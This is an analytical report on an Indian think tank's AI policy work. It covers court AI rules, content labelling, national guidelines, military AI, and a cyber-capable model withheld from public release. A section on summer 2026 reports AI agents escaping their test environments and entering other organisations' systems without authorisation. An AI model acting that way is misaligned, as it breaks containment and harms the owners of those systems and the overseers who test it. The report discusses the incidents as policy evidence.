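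The advice has had no visible effect. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that the committee had already rejected exceptions for text and data mining, so Takshashila was asking it to reverse a decision. Scaria's *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026) reports that the department had released only the first part of its paper as of May 2026. The second part will cover who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe copyright.

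### AI in the courts

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft regulations for AI throughout the judicial system. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) describes their aim as balancing efficiency with judicial independence, constitutional values and data protection. Reddy submitted *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) to the court's AI committee on 20 June.

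He supported most of the draft. It presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly, which he welcomed because Indian courts have a large backlog and too few staff. It also forbids the use of AI to decide cases, score people's risk or predict their behaviour. The Takshashila Institution's *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) sets out his five amendments:

- Let security-cleared outsiders audit the systems. The draft allows only in-house audits.
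- Test whether the officials who review AI output exercise real judgement, instead of just confirming that a reviewer exists.
- Match the checking of AI output to the stakes, so that a legal citation gets a full check and a routine notice a lighter one.
- Measure each system's performance by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status, and make a named officer or body certify that any remaining bias is acceptable.
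- Let vendors keep ownership of general models that they adapt for courts, and give them a time-limited route to approval for training on anonymised court data.

The case for outside auditors is the most convincing. The draft keeps audits in-house to protect confidential systems, but outside auditors can sign binding agreements and work on the court's premises. Reddy and Naik had made a related point about telecommunications, where India separated policy, regulation, dispute resolution and service delivery, which a single department had previously handled.

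Reddy was also right that people tend to approve what a usually reliable machine recommends. One of his remedies is to record how often officials override the AI and to investigate anyone who never does. But suppose a tool is right 99 per cent of the time and an attentive official checks 100 outputs. The chance that there is nothing to override is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of perfectly careful officials would therefore look like rubber stamps. Courts would learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many each official catches.

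Lighter checks on routine documents would save time, but a mistranslated date in a routine notice could make someone miss a hearing. The court would need to sort documents by how much an error could harm the recipient, which is not always obvious from the type of document.

The argument about vendors is the least developed. Reddy writes that three provisions may together deter capable companies, but he lists only two. One of them already lets a court accept a permanent, free licence instead of ownership, so the main obstacle is the ban on exclusive rights for the vendor. He gives no example of a company that has refused such terms. At the end of the submission, he discloses in one line that he used AI in its analysis and preparation, but he doesn't say for which parts.

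The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) says comments were arriving "from various quarters". The High Court of Uttarakhand's document of the same title (2026) gives the new closing date as 15 July. No documented change to the draft can be traced to Reddy's comments.

### Labels for synthetic content

In October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed that large social media platforms label AI-generated content. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules* (2025) calls this India's first definitive step towards regulating generative AI under its information-technology law. The label would have had to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

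Takshashila's researchers gave their personal opinions in blog posts. *Meity's yet another definitional stretch* (2025) accepts that platforms need some labelling but objects to the definition of synthetic content, which covered anything created or altered with a computer that reasonably appeared authentic. An ordinary holiday video with added music might have needed a label.

A week later, the Takshashila Institution's *Do Deepfakes Need Separate Regulations* (2025) questioned whether India needed more rules. It also considered a Danish proposal to give people a right over realistic digital copies of their appearance and performances, lasting until 50 years after death. The post said this would probably be impractical because enforcing it would take considerable state capacity.

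The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the ministry issued them. They exempt routine editing, accessibility tools and academic use, according to Rajagopalan's *India's AI Wedding Buffet* (2026). These exemptions address much of Takshashila's objection to the definition, but Takshashila was not alone in objecting to it. Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik also called it overbroad in *Rethinking India's Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content* (2025). WITNESS sent the ministry formal comments in November, according to its *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

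In other respects the ministry moved away from the posts' recommendations. It kept mandatory labels and required platforms to use automated detection tools. It also gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove a deepfake after a government order, and two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Rajagopalan, who leads research on the Indian economy at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, expects platforms to remove lawful content to be safe.

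### India's guidelines and their critics

The ministry and the government's principal scientific adviser released India's national AI guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines are close to the programme's position. They propose no separate AI law. Existing laws and regulators would handle most risks, and the government would amend the rules where it finds gaps. "Innovation over restraint" is one of their seven principles. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said around then that the government did not rule out an AI act but that it was not yet time for one.

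Rajagopalan shows that the guidelines took their principles and much of their structure from an August 2025 report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India. That report addresses who should pay when an AI system causes harm, a question the Pathway paper leaves open. Under its proposal, a bank would be responsible to its customers for any AI system it uses, but regulators would be more lenient about a first failure if the bank had followed the prescribed safeguards and reported the problem quickly. This gives customers a clear claim without discouraging banks from using AI.

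Several Indian groups wanted firmer protection when the ministry consulted on an earlier report in January 2025. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) asked for a transparent, inclusive approach based on constitutional rights. The Centre for Internet & Society welcomed the plan to coordinate AI policy across government and added its own recommendations, as did the digital-rights group SFLC.in. Jain (2026) argues in *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* that a national strategy should cover harm, privacy, data protection and jobs as well as copyright.

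The disagreement is largely about whether existing law gives people a usable remedy. The police can treat it as fraud if a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money. But a job applicant rejected by a company's software may never learn that AI was involved, so a right to complain is of little use to her. Reddy and Naik's framework treats such unequal information as a market failure that disclosure can correct. A duty to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them would therefore fit the programme's principles, and would not require a law as broad as the EU's.

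The programme and its critics are closer on the government's own use of AI. In his comments on the courts, Reddy asks for independent audits, bias tests and named responsibility, much as a digital-rights group might. He accepts such duties for courts partly because their decisions affect liberty and rights. Some private decisions, such as refusing a loan, can also do serious harm, but the programme has not proposed equally specific duties for those.

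The guidelines also disregard Reddy and Naik's warning in the framework that a government body can face conflicts when it makes policy, regulates and provides services at once. The ministry that writes the rules for AI companies also subsidises them and tries to attract their investment. Rajagopalan regards it as more of an investment promoter than a regulator. That role may explain the ministry's light rules better than any think tank's advice does.

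### Evidence of influence

There is no documented evidence that the programme's advice directly affected India's AI rules. The exemptions in the labelling rules come closest to a change it asked for, but several others had asked for them too. The clearest official use of its research was in another field, when a government training institute drew on its paper about electronics tariffs.

Matthan is a personal link between Takshashila and the rule-makers. He sat on the Reserve Bank committee whose report shaped the national guidelines, and he had commented on the Pathway paper at a Takshashila roundtable. But the bank appointed him in his capacity as a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and he has disagreed with Takshashila colleagues before, notably over their open-technology strategy. His appointment shows that someone close to the institution had access, but not that he put the programme's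 proposals to the committee.

Rajagopalan learned that some members of the committees had received a paper in which she and the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that poor countries should not copy rich countries' regulations too early. This is better evidence of influence than exists for any of Takshashila's AI papers, because it shows that specific people received a specific paper. Even so, the members may have agreed with the argument before they read it.

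There are many indirect signs that the programme's work reaches an audience. The Takshashila Institution lists six articles on AI that its researchers published in national news outlets between early August and late October 2026. Its technology course is intended partly for policymakers, and it has worked with foreign institutes such as Clingendael in the Netherlands. Over many years, these activities could change how officials think about a problem, but they could equally reach mainly people who already agree.

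Agreement with government policy is even weaker evidence of influence. The Pathway paper called for public datasets and computing capacity four months before the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which funds both, but the government was already planning a public GPU cluster when the paper appeared. On 9 November 2023, weeks before the paper came out, the ministry also set up the subcommittee behind its guidelines.

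The final court regulations could be a better test of Reddy's influence, because some of his proposals are more distinctive than others. Many people might ask for outside auditors. But if the court also required a log of how often each official overrides the AI, and no other submission had suggested one, his comments would be the likely source.

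## Commentary on frontier AI, safety and military use

Takshashila's researchers have also written about frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, mostly in columns, blog posts and short briefs. These pieces give individual opinions on events that other people reported and contain no original data. Readers can check whether the reasoning is consistent and whether later events fit it, but the pieces are not independent evidence of how dangerous the systems are.

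Most of the commentary comes from Kotasthane, Bharath Reddy, Goswami and Lokendra Sharma, and less of it from Pai. In November 2026, the Takshashila Institution's AI page displayed 12 recent blog posts and press articles, none of them by Pai. The only publication there that lists him as an author is the August paper on Chinese open models. His colleagues' views on frontier risk are not necessarily his.

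### The objection to the nuclear analogy

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. If the comparison is right, countries that have the technology should keep it from those that don't. Indians have a particular reason to dislike this conclusion, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon, and India refused to sign it.

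The comparison gained force on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It instead gave the model to about 50 companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Goswami, Das and Sharma (2026), in *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, report that Mythos found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It also succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level hacking exercises set by Britain's AI Security Institute. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. But the institute's tests had no active defenders, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos and the AI race* points out, so they do not show how Mythos would perform against a well-guarded network.

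Kotasthane made three objections to the way Americans discussed Mythos:

1. Other companies will soon match it, so it does not change what makes a country powerful. He cites a launch by Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. India should therefore treat AI as a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, and not as a weapon to get first and deny to others.
2. Americans assume that China would use such a model to attack and the United States would use it to defend. Both countries have offensive cyber capabilities and have used them. The danger is that neither has credible rules for deploying AI.
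3. If a model can find thousands of unpatched flaws, every country that runs the software is exposed, whoever trained the model. The lesson is to improve defences, and chip exports have little to do with it.

Kotasthane's point about defences is the strongest, because it would hold even if he were wrong about everything else. His claim that others will catch up relies on a product launch, which is weak evidence of equal ability. Quick imitation also does not distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States. The better distinction is that bomb-grade uranium is scarce and has few civilian uses, while anyone can copy a model's parameters and use them for almost anything. As for American and Chinese intentions, a Washington official could agree with him completely and still want the United States to have the tool first.

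Other Indian commentators still use the nuclear analogy. A column carried by IMPRI compares America's position after Mythos with the four years in which it alone had the atomic bomb. On that reading, India would want its own Mythos. Mint's *As the AI race heats up, nations must join hands to restrain the five horsemen of an AI apocalypse* proposes the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests as the best model for AI. The column counts India among the countries that rejected this treaty as unequal, but India signed it. The test ban applied the same rule to every member, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty divided countries into those that could have the bomb and those that could not. Kotasthane objects to the second kind of arrangement, and his three points do not rule out limits on AI that would bind the United States and China as well as India.

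### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A month before Mythos, Anthropic had found that the nuclear analogy could work against it. The company refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* dates the formal notice to 4 March 2026 and calls it unprecedented against an American company.

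The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a post from 10 March 2026, argues that Anthropic helped make the case against itself. Frontier labs spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and presenting themselves as its responsible stewards. But if AI is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. The labs did not foresee that a government might agree with them about AI's power but reject them as its stewards.

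The US government took a similar step again in June, with an order against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. According to The Spectator, officials raised national-security concerns, and the government told the company to suspend access for non-US persons. The post therefore identified a real danger for the labs, but its argument proves less than it seems to, because a government can have the right to regulate a dangerous product without having the right to make a company sell it for every purpose.

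The post's author also calls the non-proliferation analogy an attempt at regulatory capture, which means getting rules that protect established firms from competitors. The evidence is that such rules would benefit the labs, which is true but does not establish their motive. Krasodomski (2026) is more careful in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House after a later warning from Anthropic. He thinks the warning deserves serious attention but should not become a cover for entrenching American labs.

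The weakest part of the post is its judgement that both sides' positions were "somewhat performative". The author reasons that the military would mostly use generative AI for text, code, analysis and simulations, and would not let it decide whom to kill. A Pentagon task force had warned that these models make things up and cannot explain their answers. But the Pentagon's list of intended uses, which the post reproduces, includes intelligence activities and "uncrewed and autonomous systems", the areas that Anthropic's two conditions covered.

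AI analysis can also shape a lethal decision that a person still makes. Mint's column describes some models that extract patterns of behaviour from intercepted communications and others that use those patterns to select targets. An officer may approve every strike and still rely on target selections he has no time to check. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues more generally that flexible rules on AI use weaken human judgement in ways that are hard to notice and harder to reverse. If so, the dispute was about present uses as well as future ones.

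The author expected Anthropic to settle and accept "all lawful purposes" rather than win in court. Hindustan Times reported that by June the company was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Relations had therefore not broken down completely, but this does not show what terms the military obtained.

### Who should set the terms for military AI

The programme had studied military AI before this dispute. The Takshashila Institution lists *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* among its longer analyses, and its researchers wrote about the subject again in 2026 in press columns such as *Anthropic vs Hegseth*, *AI ethics and state power* and *Democracy, authoritarianism and the dilemma posed by military AI*.

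In a column carried by LexisNexis, Bharath Reddy argues that armed forces will inevitably adopt generative AI. He does not trust a company's rules to restrain them, because a government can override the company, replace it or pressure it into giving way. He wants groups of states to commit to meaningful human control over lethal decisions, a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and technical standards that auditors can check.

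Reddy is right that a contract with one supplier is a fragile safeguard. But he says the commitments must apply universally to work, and a group of willing states cannot bind the others. Even a narrow commitment has proved hard to sustain. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government mentioned that commitment in its account of the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities built at home*.

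Sandeep Kumar Shukla, director of the technology institute IIIT Hyderabad, took a similar position in a 2026 Mint interview, *US-China rivalry threatens global AI safeguards; IIIT Hyderabad director flags Israel challenge*. He would regulate military uses of AI instead of trying to stop countries from developing it, and would also have frontier systems inspected. He thinks a global agreement could take decades.

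### Preparing India for Mythos

No Indian company was in Project Glasswing at the start, which made Kotasthane's advice about defences urgent. Bharath Reddy and Shobhankita Reddy addressed the problem in *How India should prepare for the Mythos era*, a column for The Indian Express. According to a summary by Goswami and colleagues, they suggested that India use the AI models it already has, including open-source ones, to look for flaws in its own systems, and train people to "contextualise, triage and prioritise" what the models find. A model may find thousands of flaws, and someone has to work out which are harmless and which would let an attacker into a power grid.

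Goswami, Das and Sharma made three recommendations of their own in May:

- India should seek early access to Mythos. Its leverage is the more than 2,100 offices in India where multinationals, including many Glasswing members, do engineering and support work. An attack on an Indian city's electricity supply would hurt them too.
- A small task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator should track dangerous models and prepare responses for operators of critical infrastructure. The agency that protects this infrastructure should monitor it continuously instead of relying on periodic audits.
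- India should write the sharing of AI-discovered flaws into its agreements with the United States, Britain, Australia, the European Union and the Quad, and take a larger part in the bodies that set internet standards.

The task force that Goswami and colleagues propose would send its recommendations to the coordinator, who can only coordinate other agencies and not give them orders. They call this a "crucial limitation". India's computer emergency team had advised organisations to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw within hours, and a body that cannot order a repair may be too slow for that. Work on internet standards takes years but is worth doing for other reasons.

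The brief includes a causal loop diagram in which attackers with Mythos find more flaws, break into more systems, and use what they gain to find still more. Faster patching slows this loop by lowering the "rate of vulnerability discovery". But the diagram should separate the flaws attackers find from those defenders find, because defenders are given Mythos to find more flaws.

India made some progress in late May, when Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies testing their software against Mythos in a secure environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). But the June order showed that leverage over multinationals could not guarantee access that Washington could withdraw. The Reddys' advice to work with whatever models India already has proved more robust, and the information-technology ministry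 was soon doing so with models weaker than Mythos.

### Why governments choose speed

Bharath Reddy read the programme's annual report as concluding that governments keep putting speed ahead of safety. In July he tried to explain why they do this even when the public wants restraint. He drew a causal loop diagram centred on what Taylor calls "creative insecurity", which drives two reinforcing loops.

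He calls one the Build Race. An insecure government adopts an industrial policy, which attracts investment and makes the country's AI more capable. Its rival then feels less secure and does the same.

The other loop, the Sinking Floor, concerns international rules. Insecurity makes governments less willing to accept binding commitments (−), which weakens agreements (+). Weaker agreements are less credible (+), and lower credibility increases insecurity (−). The two minus signs make the loop reinforcing, so it could also run in the opposite direction. An agreement that worked would make governments feel safer and the next agreement easier to reach.

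A balancing loop, the Lagging Brake, works against these. People see harm from AI, demand oversight and eventually get regulation. The brake is slow because harm takes time to appear. Companies also lobby harder as investment grows, and once thousands of firms run capable models, regulators no longer have a few obvious targets.

Reddy argues that the pattern could change if a shocking event, such as Mythos, made governments act before the usual delay had passed, or if governments got better at monitoring AI and so responded faster. He presents these as ways to flip the reinforcing loops, but they mainly speed up the brake. To reverse the Sinking Floor, governments would need a way to reassure their rivals, such as the inspections Shukla proposes. Reddy's call for commitments on military AI faces the same obstacle, since his diagram implies that insecure states will refuse them.

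His evidence for the Sinking Floor is the series of AI summits, in which he sees broader declarations and weaker commitments. He writes that the "two most capable states" walked away in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign there, while China signed. He may still be right about the trend, since the declaration was not binding and China gave up little by signing it, but the Paris summit is not an example of both leading powers rejecting a common position.

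### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer, AI agents under test got into other organisations' real systems, which was the kind of shock Reddy had in mind. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) counts an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models, among the incidents that showed the need for stronger testing and safeguards. Amodei called on the industry to pace its development so that safety work could keep up, but said this did not mean halting model training.

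Reddy responded in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, published in The Indian Express on 25 September. He wrote that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all escaped their test environments in recent months, and he blamed poor design of those environments. Poor design explains how the agents escaped, but not why they then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A better test environment would contain such behaviour during testing, but the same tendency could reappear when customers use the agents.

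He thinks neither companies nor countries can slow down alone. A lab that delays a model may lose users and investors to its competitors, and a government that restrains its labs may lose ground to its rival. Reddy mentions Amodei's statement at the United Nations that Anthropic would slow development, which is a partial exception. But a promise is weak evidence that a lab would hold back once it started losing customers as a result, and Amodei also wants other companies to coordinate with his.

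Reddy expected Washington and Beijing to cooperate, if at all, in three areas:

- a channel for reporting serious incidents and clarifying who was behind an attack
- common methods for testing models and the environments that contain them
- identity checks and monitoring for users of models with strong hacking abilities

The summit produced a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise to meet again by November. Reddy had rated the channel the most feasible of the three, although Washington had already proposed it when he wrote. Neither government agreed to slow its labs. Trump called the case for a slowdown a "hoax", and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings as fear-mongering.

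These events support Reddy's pessimism about the Build Race, but they also suggest that a shock can have the wrong effect. When the American government became alarmed about powerful models in June, it quickly cut off foreigners. A shock that leads each government to guard its own models more closely would leave its rivals less secure.

### The argument for holding models back

Supporters of controls can answer the programme's writers partly from those writers' own premises. Even if Reddy is right that no country dares to slow down while its rival is close behind, a country with a comfortable lead could do so. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks democracies should pace their development while keeping their lead over China. Restrictions on chips and models help to preserve that lead, and so give the labs time for safety work.

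This is a serious problem for Kotasthane, who wants several competing AI ecosystems so that India has more suppliers. Each additional competitor is another party that has to agree before anyone can safely slow down, a drawback he does not discuss. On the other hand, controls may make it harder to reach the global agreement that Amodei ultimately wants. China's Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" for widening the gap and then negotiating from strength.

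Kotasthane's view that others will soon catch up also depends on leads staying short. Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, an American's essay on the Delhi summit of February 2026, warns that frontier systems may be close to improving themselves, and that countries that bet against them will fall far behind. If systems did start improving themselves, a lead of a few months could grow. The essay urges countries like India to adopt frontier systems quickly, and does not call for controls on diffusion. Kotasthane also favours quick adoption, though he expects good open models to meet many of India's needs.

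For hacking tools, the case for delay is more concrete. A company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get an equivalent. The programme's August paper put Chinese open models about six months behind the frontier, so suppose the head start is six months. If operators fix half of their remaining flaws each month, the share still open at the end is

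0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

If they fix only a tenth each month, it is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent

A head start therefore helps organisations that patch quickly much more than those that don't. The better defences Kotasthane recommends would make delay more useful.

Takshashila's writers disagree on how tightly to restrict AI models. Sridhar Krishna argued in the programme's newsletter that Anthropic should release Mythos with restrictions, verifying users' identities and giving them different levels of access. Goswami, Das and Sharma doubted that the company could build reliable limits into the model's answers. Reddy sees some use for identity checks but concedes that they conflict with open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor or revoke. Kotasthane's opposition to any coalition that restricts open models dates from before the summer's incidents.

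Who gets the head start matters a lot for India. When an American company repairs a widely used operating system, Indian users can install the repair too. But nobody in the original Glasswing group had much reason to look for flaws in Finacle, the banking software that Infosys sells. Infosys has to repair Finacle itself, and a delay helps only if Infosys can test with the restricted model, or something nearly as good, before attackers can.
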